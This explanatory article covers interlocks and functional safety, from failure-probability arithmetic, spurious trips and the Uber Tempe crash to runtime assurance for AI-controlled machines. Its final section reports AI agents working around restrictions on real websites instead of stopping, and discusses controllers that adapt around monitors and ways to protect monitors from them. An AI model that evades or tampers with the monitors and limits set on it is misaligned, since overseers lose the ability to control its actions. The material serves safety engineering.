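The probability of imperfection is also the hardest number to justify. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from one in a hundred to one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly, preferably with mathematical proofs. They acknowledge, however, that nobody has experience in estimating this probability. A single failure in the final tests disproves perfection, and the designers then have to replace the channel.

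### What testing can show

Assessors have firmer evidence for the complex channel. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that random testing can demonstrate failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 demands. This requires tests that present each situation as often as it occurs in real use, and a reliable way to recognise a wrong response.

If a channel fails on each demand with probability p, it handles n independent demands in a row without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a channel fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, testers therefore need about 30,000 demands without a failure. That is practical if they can simulate each demand in seconds.

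Aviation needs far lower failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby give one explanation of the usual target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If an aircraft has 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure and none should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each kind must occur less than about once per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate for one kind would take three billion hours without a failure, 300 times the fleet's total flying time.

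In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from this kind of calculation that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, still require too much testing, and so does adding a second program. Before multiplying two modest failure rates, a manufacturer must show that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can show that when the combined rate must be so low.

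### Are the numbers worth having?

Leveson objects that risk calculations leave out whatever is hard to quantify, especially wrong requirements. Her example is AECL's claim that new switch logic had made the Therac-25 safer by five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner suspect that the company combined the failure probability of a switch, typically one in 100,000, with those of the other interlocks. The calculation omitted the software, so it did not cover the counter fault that caused the last overdose in Yakima.

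In her 2017 review, Leveson reports that every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years followed a risk assessment used to argue that it couldn't happen. She also argues that anyone who knew enough about a software flaw to calculate its probability could fix it. As an alternative, she describes SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and excludes probabilities of future events. The Navy had lost a submarine about every three years before the programme began in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE covered.

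This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because accident investigators rarely see the machines whose risk assessments were right. SUBSAFE also changed much more than the use of probabilities, so its record mainly shows that an organisation can be very safe without using probabilities.

British safety practice expects companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues that measuring software reliability helps companies show that they have done this. He accepts that measurement won't be practical for every system, but warns that a company that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

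Littlewood and Rushby's C partly addresses Leveson's objection, because it explicitly includes the risk from wrong requirements and other shared mistakes. But someone still has to choose the value of C, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure may choose one that is too low.

Calculations are more reliable for comparing designs than for stating how safe a machine is. In the two-channel example with a β of 2 per cent, adding a third identical channel exposed to the same shared causes of failure would reduce joint failures only from 21 to 20 per million demands. Lowering β to 1 per cent, perhaps by giving the existing channels separate power supplies, would reduce them to 11. Even if both estimates are off by a factor of three, separate power supplies are the better choice.

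## What happens when stopping is dangerous or the interlock stops the machine without cause?

Calculations of how much safety a second channel adds count every stop as a success. This is reasonable for a robot arm behind a fence, because cutting the power removes the danger. But some machines protect people only while they keep running. Even where stopping is harmless, needless stops give people a reason to weaken the interlock or switch it off.

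### Machines that have to keep running

Switching off a car in the fast lane of a motorway doesn't make it safe. If the engine dies at 120 km/h, the drivers behind have a few seconds to react. If the power steering cuts out in a bend, the wheel suddenly becomes much harder to turn. A driverless car that brakes to a halt in its lane after a computer fault may only replace one danger with another.

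A ventilator breathes for patients who can't do so themselves, and a few minutes without oxygen can cause brain damage. The interlock against excessive pressure releases gas and then lets the breathing continue. If the machine fails completely, a valve lets in room air, but this helps only patients who can still breathe a little. For the others, an alarm alerts staff, who must pump air by hand.

Insulin pumps are an intermediate case because stopping one is safe for only a limited time. Stopping for an hour is usually harmless, and it is the right response when blood sugar is falling. But someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

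### Keeping control after a fault

The simplest alternative to switching off is to keep running at reduced performance. Toyota's cars, for example, limited the throttle opening after one pedal sensor failed. A reduced mode of this kind counts as a safe state under ISO 26262.

Some reduced modes are acceptable only briefly. If a car can't reach a safe state quickly enough, ISO 26262 requires the manufacturer to specify an *emergency operation* that keeps people safe until it can. Suppose one of a car's two steering channels fails, leaving the other without a backup. If the remaining channel fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing all steering is about one in six million during a ten-minute drive to a safe stopping place, and one in 100,000 if the car is driven for another ten hours.

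A *fail-operational* design keeps a function working after a fault, and it needs more hardware than a design that may stop. Two computers that compare results are enough for a machine that can stop, since any disagreement can trigger the stop. They aren't enough for a machine that has to keep running, because a disagreement doesn't show which computer is wrong. Designers can add a third computer and follow the majority, or build each channel as a self-checking pair that drops out when its two halves disagree.

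The motors and brakes also need backups. A steering motor can have two sets of windings, each with its own electronics and power supply, so that one failure leaves about half the force. With ordinary hydraulic brakes, the driver provides the backup by pressing the pedal. A car with nobody in the driver's seat needs a second device that can apply the brakes, with its own power supply.

Other machines can stop safely as long as the power stays on. One type of protective stop for robot arms halts the arm but keeps the power on. It suits a gripper that holds a heavy part with an electromagnet, because the part would drop without power.

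### Robots that have to balance

A two-legged robot needs both power and working software to stand still. It collapses if its motors go slack and topples like a post if its joints lock. The top of a 1.7-metre post hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, almost 30 times the speed limit for a robot arm when a technician is inside the fence.

The robot could squat or sit down before cutting the power, or cut power to its arms while its legs keep balancing. Either way, the balance software has to work during the stop, so it becomes part of the protective function and needs an integrity level. This makes the interlock much less simple. If the balance software is faulty, the best remaining protection may be to keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them.

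Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that have to balance. In its notice of the proposal for a new standard, BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether on legs or wheels. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

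In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft, with more rounds of comments and voting to come. It does not cover robots that an operator steers continuously or robots in places open to the public. A second part will cover integration. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that, according to a guide, none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots had been published.

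China has issued six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require a robot to update its joint and posture data at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. They suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Most of the published figures describe how well a working robot should perform, which is useful for balance, but they don't specify what the robot should do after a fault.

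Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, including ways to handle falls and hardware failures, while far fewer dealt with standards.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

A *spurious trip* is an intervention when there is no danger. An interlock that acts on an uncertain measurement will sometimes trip spuriously and sometimes miss a danger. Moving its threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

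Suppose an emergency-braking system gives every object ahead a danger score. Harmless objects such as bridges and drain covers score 20 on average, and real collision dangers score 70. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The cars in a fleet meet a million harmless objects for every 100 real dangers.

| The car brakes above a score of | Spurious trips per million harmless objects | Missed dangers per 100 |
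|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,350 | 2 |
| 55 | 233 | 7 |
| 60 | 32 | 16 |
| 65 | 3 | 31 |

At a threshold of 50, the system catches 98 of the 100 dangers, but more than nine in ten of its interventions are spurious because harmless objects are so common. Raising the threshold to 60 removes almost all the spurious interventions but misses 14 more dangers. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. If the standard deviation fell to 8, a threshold of 50 would give about 88 spurious interventions and less than one missed danger.

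Several sensors can also help, depending on how the designer combines them. Suppose each sensor misses one danger in 100 and raises a false alarm in one of 100,000 harmless situations, and their errors are independent. If either of two sensors can stop the machine, the pair misses one danger in 10,000 but has twice as many spurious trips. If both must agree before the machine stops, spurious trips almost disappear, but the pair misses two dangers in 100. A majority vote among three sensors misses about three dangers in 10,000 and almost never trips without cause. Real sensors share some causes of error, so the actual gain is smaller.

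It is cheaper to wait for a few more readings before acting, but the wait uses up part of the fault-tolerant time interval.

### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking is now the most widespread protective function with this problem. On 2 December 2026, IIHS, the US insurers' research institute, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* that 20 carmakers had fulfilled a promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States.

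Some of these systems brake hard when the road ahead is clear, and a driver following closely may then hit the car from behind. The US regulator, NHTSA, has investigated several models. In April 2024 it extended an investigation of Honda's CR-V and Accord to about three million vehicles (Carrier Management, 2024). NHTSA had received 1,294 consumer complaints. These complaints and Honda's own records included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may relate to the problem. Honda suggested some customers didn't understand the system's limits. Many customers said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. A separate investigation of the Honda Insight and Passport covered 475 reports and three crashes, according to NHTSA.

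NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which covers an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks in the United States, lists 347 reports of false braking, including 24 that involved a crash. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by only five miles per hour. But some trucks of the same models and years had a different supplier's braking system, and their owners reported significantly fewer problems. The design of the system therefore seems to matter, since drivers' readiness to complain probably doesn't explain the difference. The investigation was still open in April 2026, when the agency sent Daimler *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

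None of these figures is a rate of spurious trips, because many drivers never report a brief jolt and investigators often can't check whether the road was clear.

A federal rule due to apply from September 2029 covers both failing to brake and braking without cause. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to avoid hitting test vehicles and pedestrian dummies. The car must also drive over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks without adding 0.25 g or more of braking. Braking at 0.25 g for one second slows a car by about 9 km/h. The rule's general conditions exclude bridges, overhead signs and rain from the test track, so a car could pass the false-braking test and still brake for a motorway sign.

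On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate until 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explained that current cars still have trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light, and asked for data on false braking. A road-safety group quoted in Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. More time could let carmakers reduce both problems, but in the meantime people will die in crashes that better braking would have prevented.

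### The Uber test car in Tempe

Fear of spurious trips contributed to a death on 18 March 2018. Uber was testing its automated driving system on a Volvo XC90 in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

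The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals. And the car's brake module had no way to prioritize one system if both sent braking commands.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

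With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected an emergency but held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this "action suppression" because a false alarm could cause a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

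After that, the system was also limited to braking at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could build up only gradually. If that wasn't enough to prevent a collision, the system didn't brake hard to soften the impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, began to steer just before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

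A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that removing only one of the restrictions would have made little difference. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Immediate full braking would therefore have avoided the impact or made it slow. With either the one-second delay or Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

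Volvo simulated what its disabled system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. They are still good evidence that the system would have made the crash much less severe.

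The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber then changed the design to keep Volvo's braking available during tests and to let its own system brake hard even when it couldn't prevent a collision.

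### Bypassed guards

Uber's engineers disabled a protective function as part of a design. Factory workers can often disable one in a minute, for instance by taping a spare magnet to a switch so that it registers an open guard as closed.

The best-known study of how often people defeat protective devices comes from the German accident insurers. For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected estimates from nearly 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), the study found that people had defeated about 37 per cent of protective devices, temporarily or permanently, on newer machines as well as old ones.

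A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, asked 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, 10 per cent permanently. In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6 per cent. The two studies don't show a clear decline, because the first counted protective devices in metalworking and the second counted machines in many industries. The insurers also recruited respondents through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people who already considered bypassing a problem. Even half the estimated share would far exceed any failure rate that an integrity level allows.

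People seem to bypass safeguards mainly because the safeguards get in the way of their work. Asked when bypassing is most common, 63 per cent of respondents named troubleshooting, and just over half named set-up and repair. All these tasks require someone to watch the machine move from close by. Movable guards with interlocks were bypassed most often, and light barriers and similar devices least often. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise blames most bypassing on protection that doesn't fit the way people operate the machine. The survey had no question about spurious trips, so it can't show how much they contribute.

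Half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass. The estimated share of affected machines was 33 per cent where managers tolerated the practice and 23 per cent elsewhere. About a quarter of respondents knew of an accident caused by a bypass in a company they worked for or supervised. In DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), experts estimate that bypassing causes about a quarter of all accidents at work on machines.

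Standards now treat bypassing partly as a design fault. EU machinery law requires guards and protective devices that people can't easily bypass. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, also requires the designer to minimise people's motivation to bypass them. The designer goes through each task, including set-up, cleaning and fault-finding, and asks whether people can do it with the interlock working and whether bypassing would make it faster or easier. If people have an incentive to bypass the interlock, the designer first tries to remove it by changing the machine or adding a suitable operating mode, such as slow movement with the guard open while the worker holds an enabling switch.

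If people still have a reason to bypass the interlock, the designer has to make bypassing harder. The designer can put the switch out of reach and fasten it with screws that ordinary tools don't fit. The part that activates the switch can carry one of more than a thousand codes, so a spare from another machine won't work. The controller can also check whether the guard opens when it should. If workers load parts for a whole shift and the guard never opens, someone has probably taped a magnet to its switch.

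The American braking rule relies more on prohibition. Carmakers may not provide an off switch, except in cases such as police vehicles and towing, and the system must normally return to its standard setting each time the car starts. Drivers whose cars brake without cause will therefore have no legitimate way to turn the system off permanently, which makes the narrow test for false braking a more serious weakness.

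## Can a conventional interlock contain a machine controlled by AI?

The main controllers described so far were programs that engineers wrote line by line. More and more cars and robots instead run on models that learn their behaviour from training data and that nobody can review line by line. A speed monitor or a steel stop works as well on these machines as on any other, because neither depends on how the controller reaches its decisions. Such an interlock can contain the dangers it measures, as long as the controller can't alter it.

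### The supervision function in TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, covers the use of conventional protective functions to keep an AI-controlled machine safe. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides on the draft, describes two ways to do this. In the first, a detector switches from the learned model to a backup without AI, which may simply stop the machine. In the second, a *supervision function* uses fixed constraints to determine which actions are safe and restricts the model to those. Where neither a backup nor usable limits exist, the slides propose having several learned models vote, but these can fail together, as other redundant programs can.

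The ISO/IEC report also grades how close an AI component comes to the protective functions. At usage level D, the AI has no effect on them because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes such a model, which helps operators judge where leaking gas will spread. The plant's protective function is independent of the model, so a wrong prediction doesn't remove the protection.

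Level C covers AI that is outside the protective function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act. Many AI controllers probably belong here. A monitor that fails one time in 200 allows an accident about once in 200 years if it has to act once a year, but about once every four years if a learned controller makes it act once a week.

TR 5469 gives designers information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft in October 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part again includes in its scope conventional protective functions around a system that uses AI.

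### Sha's Simplex architecture

The arrangement is older than today's AI. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises the idea as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Engineers call it the *Simplex architecture*. A decision module chooses whether the machine is driven by a complex controller that nobody can fully verify or a simple, verified fallback controller.

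Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Bubble sort is slow, but short enough to prove correct. A faster program may be too complicated to prove correct. Sha lets the fast program only rearrange the items, not add, change or delete any. It is then easy to check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person takes the place of the fast program.

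A moving machine is harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a particular steering command is the right one. Sha's switching rule therefore tests whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If it might not be, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise, the module accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is the right one.

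Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while the secondary one used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had flown for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the old control laws could take over. Sha also mentions infusion pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will use the button, so the pump has to be safe however it is pressed.

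Aviation software has assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), if the monitor and backup meet Level A, current practice could allow Level C for the complex function, provided it is traditional software. ISO 26262 has a similar split, with ASIL D for the safety mechanism and ordinary quality management for the rest.

Sha requires that the complex part be unable to corrupt the simple part and that the simple part always run on time. The original design didn't fully guarantee either condition. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the design protects only against faults in the complex part, so a fault in a shared operating system can crash the simple part too. Sha's group was working on moving the simple part into a programmable gate array, the remedy Favaro and Piovesan also chose for their speed check.

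### Acting while the machine can still stop

*Runtime assurance* is the broader name for Simplex and similar designs. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule yet from states that are actually safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor has to keep the system within the states that are actually safe, and which states those are depends on what the fallback can do.

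Take a warehouse cart that a learned model drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second. The fallback is full braking at 3 metres per second squared, so the cart needs 3²/(2 × 3), or 1.5 metres, to stop. A monitor that waits until 1.5 metres is too late. It checks only every 50 milliseconds, the brakes take another 150 to grip, and in the meantime the model may still be accelerating the cart, at up to 2 metres per second squared. With a delay τ, an acceleration a and a braking rate b, the distance the monitor must allow at speed v is

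d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b.

The cart travels 0.64 metres during the delay and 1.93 metres while braking, or 2.57 metres in total. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the total rises to 4.49 metres.

| Monitor's limit | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 m | Hits the wall at 2.5 m/s | Hits the wall at 3.0 m/s |
| 2.57 m | Just stops | Hits the wall at 2.4 m/s |
| 4.49 m | Stops 1.9 m early | Just stops |

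The only fact about the model in the formula is the most it can make the motors do, so retraining the model doesn't change the limit. The limit does change with how wet the floor is. A designer who always assumes a wet floor gives up nearly two metres of useful space on a dry one, and the cart may be unable to do its job in a narrow aisle. Most of the practical argument about runtime assurance is over this kind of loss.

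A machine that can't simply stop needs another safe state. For a fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly safely for as long as necessary. Much of the difficulty in certifying humanoids is finding an equivalent for one that is standing.

### Filters that correct instead of switching

Switching between two controllers can be rough. Near the boundary the machine may flip back and forth, which wears out actuators and throws passengers about. A gentler *safety filter* replaces each unsafe command with the closest safe one. If u_des is the command the model wants, the filter solves

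minimise |u − u_des|² over all commands u that keep the machine recoverable.

As the cart nears its limit, the filter would first reduce the acceleration, then brake lightly. This takes more computation, and the monitor is harder to verify than one that makes a single comparison.

The strongest field evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot blacked out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To find out what counts as interference, they had pilots dive at the ground and pull out when they felt they had to. The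 resulting rule was that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. One pilot thought that a single false recovery would lead pilots to switch the system off.

Experiments with learned controllers are smaller. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained a driving planner on human demonstrations and added a rule-based layer that checks each decision and can replace it. In simulation the layer removed 95 per cent of the planner's collisions, which is a large gain from a simple check, but it did not prevent them all. The team then drove a real car with the system in San Francisco.

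*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) tested a supervisor on a 6,000-kilogram robot. Such a robot could switch forever between a learned controller that strays and a fallback that corrects it, without ever reaching its goal. The supervisor therefore records the progress lost at each switch as a debt, and the fallback must regain more than that before the learned controller resumes control. Under the proof's assumptions, the robot reaches its goal after a finite number of switches. In 24 trials, the fallback returned control to the learned controller eight times. Even a perfect record over 24 trials would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 12 per cent of runs go wrong, so confidence in the design depends mostly on the proof and its assumptions.

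*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tries to reduce the lost performance by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the situation. The method kept the sideways deviation below its limit of 1 metre. The calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. A protective function has to meet its deadline every time, so it must be designed for the worst case. The paper calls for more work on the gap between the average and worst-case times.

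### Cars with a learned planner

NVIDIA says that a learned model it supplies for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA does the core driving, turning sensor data into manoeuvres, while a "parallel classical safety stack", which it also supplies, adds guardrails. The system is Level 2 driver assistance, so the driver must still watch the road and is a further layer of protection.

NVIDIA described its robotaxi software in more detail in June 2026. The operating system complies with ISO 26262 at ASIL D, and a hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions. The guardrails that run on top are deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, and NVIDIA gives no integrity level for them. The operating system's ASIL D compliance means that the platform is fit to run an ASIL D function if somebody develops one, not that the guardrails themselves meet ASIL D.

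Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that checks the trajectories of its generative model. Waymo doesn't state whether this layer is rule-based or learned, or give it an integrity level. The same model also produces signals for validating trajectories, so the check may share some of the model's mistakes about what is on the road. Waymo reported over 100 million driverless miles with less than a tenth of human drivers' rate of serious-injury crashes. That record is far better evidence of safety than any architecture diagram, but it covers the whole car and doesn't show how often the validation layer had to intervene.

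Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving systems, uses three subsystems: a primary that plans, a guardian that checks the plan, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025) reports that the system is meant to fail only when at least two of the three fail. If the primary plans badly, the guardian catches it, and if the guardian wrongly rejects a good plan, the fallback still drives safely. If each subsystem failed independently once in 1,000 decisions, the whole system would fail about three times in a million. In experiments, separately written programs have never come close to failing independently, though Mobileye's use of different sensors should help.

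In March 2026 the certification company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 driving, in which cars need no driver within their operating area, according to Mobileye (2026). The recommendation covers how the company organises its safety work and does not give the guardian an integrity level. Einride, which runs driverless lorries without a cab, combines learned navigation with a deterministic safety check and cites ISO 26262 in its safety case, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026).

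### Robots run by large models

Control and safety are most cleanly separated when a learned model drives an ordinary industrial arm. The model sends motion commands, and the arm's own safety controller still enforces its limits on speed, force and position. On a Universal Robots arm, those limits are rated PL d, Category 3, whether the commands come from a program or a neural network.

Humanoids have inherited nothing similar from earlier machines. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (June 2026) presents a computer for robots with a separate safety processor that has its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA calls the processor "SIL 3 capable", which means a robot maker may use it in a SIL 3 function but still has to design the rest of that function and prove that it works. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building the computer into its system for detecting people and plans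 to have the result inspected and then certified.

| Machine | What limits the learned controller | Stated rating |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm (Universal Robots) | The arm's own safety controller | PL d, Category 3 |
| Robotaxi software (NVIDIA) | Rule-based guardrails | ASIL D for the operating system, none given for the guardrails |
| Robotaxi (Waymo) | Onboard validation layer | None given |
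| Humanoid (Agility's Digit) | Detection of people, in development | SIL 3 capable processor, function not yet certified |

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the figure measures only how often the robot completed the task. A dropped part and an arm that hits a worker would both count simply as failures. When the company introduced the first Gemini Robotics models in 2025, it said developers could connect them to low-level safety controllers specific to each robot. Whoever builds the robot is then responsible for a rated limit.

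Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure fired him days after his most thorough complaints. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called the allegations falsehoods. Whichever side is right, an outside laboratory could measure how hard a robot can hit, and a rated force limit could cap that force.

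### Limits that hold for any controller

Energy, speed, force and space are properties of the machine's motion, so a limit on them holds whatever the controller commands, even after an update. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety mechanism doesn't need to be verified again when the main controller changes, or verified more extensively when the controller grows more complex. For a model retrained every few weeks, this is a large advantage over verifying the model itself. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance doesn't replace some confidence in the main controller.

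The interlock's limits rest on assumptions about the machine, and a learned controller can invalidate them. A conventional robot cell has one gripper and one kind of part, so the integrator enters the load once. A general-purpose robot may pick up a 5-kilogram box and then a 15-kilogram one, and a speed limit calculated for the first is too high for the second. The robot may also pick up a knife. An interlock for such a machine has to measure the load itself or assume the heaviest one the arm can lift, which slows the robot even when it carries something lighter.

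### Harm within the limits

Suppose a hospital robot brings a patient the wrong medicine. It approaches at walking pace, stops at the right distance and holds out the box with a force of a few newtons. Every interlock works correctly, but the patient may still die. The danger depends on what the medicine is and who receives it, and speed and force sensors detect neither.

Designers can sometimes turn a danger like this into something measurable. For example, the gripper could stay locked until a scanner has matched the barcode on the box with the one on the patient's wristband. This is a proper interlock, simple and independent of the model, but it deals with only one hazard, which someone had to anticipate.

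Hazard analysis begins by listing what could go wrong, and the list for a welding robot is short because the robot only welds. A household robot that follows spoken requests can leave a pan on the stove, block a fire exit with a chair or let a toddler out of the front door. Each of these hazards could have its own interlock, but nobody could list every hazard in advance, and a kitchen with an interlock for every foreseeable one would hardly be usable. Conventional protection can keep such a robot from crushing or striking people, but preventing most other harm depends on the model's judgement.

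Mistakes of judgement are also hard to catch. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* says that monitors detect a lost function more readily than a wrong one, and that the same is likely to be true of AI. A learned model that has misinterpreted its task keeps sending smooth, plausible commands, so it does not trip a watchdog that detects when a controller stops sending them.

### A controller that works around restrictions

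The failure analysis in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 treats faults as events with no purpose behind them. The need to open a contactor doesn't cause it to weld shut, and a units error has no connection with the gaps in a speed monitor. But if a restriction blocks one way for an AI agent to reach its goal, the agent may try another, which may bypass the restriction.

Anthropic reported behaviour of this kind in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These cases occurred in software, where an agent has many tools and many ways to reach a result. A motion model that outputs only joint angles has far fewer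 options, so the cases are indirect evidence about machinery. That difference is shrinking, however, because some robots now pair a motion model with a large language model that plans the work and can call outside software.

Such behaviour undermines Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication of two probabilities, which requires that a hidden flaw in the monitor has no influence on when the controller fails. This no longer holds when the controller adapts to whatever stops it, because a flaw in the monitor can then lead the controller into a dangerous state. The controller's own reliability therefore no longer lowers the bound on the probability of system failure per demand. If the controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100. Safety then depends on the monitor having no flaws, which is a strong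 argument for keeping it very simple.

A monitor that checks only the machine's state is still somewhat useful here, because it responds the same way to an accident and an attack. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) used a Simplex design on a drone for this reason. When the drone leaves its safe envelope, the decision module switches to the safety controller, whether the cause is a bug or an intruder.

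The monitor itself still needs protection. Sha's condition that the complex part must not corrupt the simple one originally concerned accidents, and the usual checks for freedom from interference, such as checksums and duplicate values, are designed to catch accidental damage. The designer needs security measures against a controller that might change a setting on purpose. The AI should have no write access to the limits, the monitor's program, the reset or the off switch. It shouldn't share a network or login details with the tools engineers use to configure them. Every intervention should go into a record that people read and the AI can't edit, since a rising number of trips may be the first sign that the controller is pressing against its limits.

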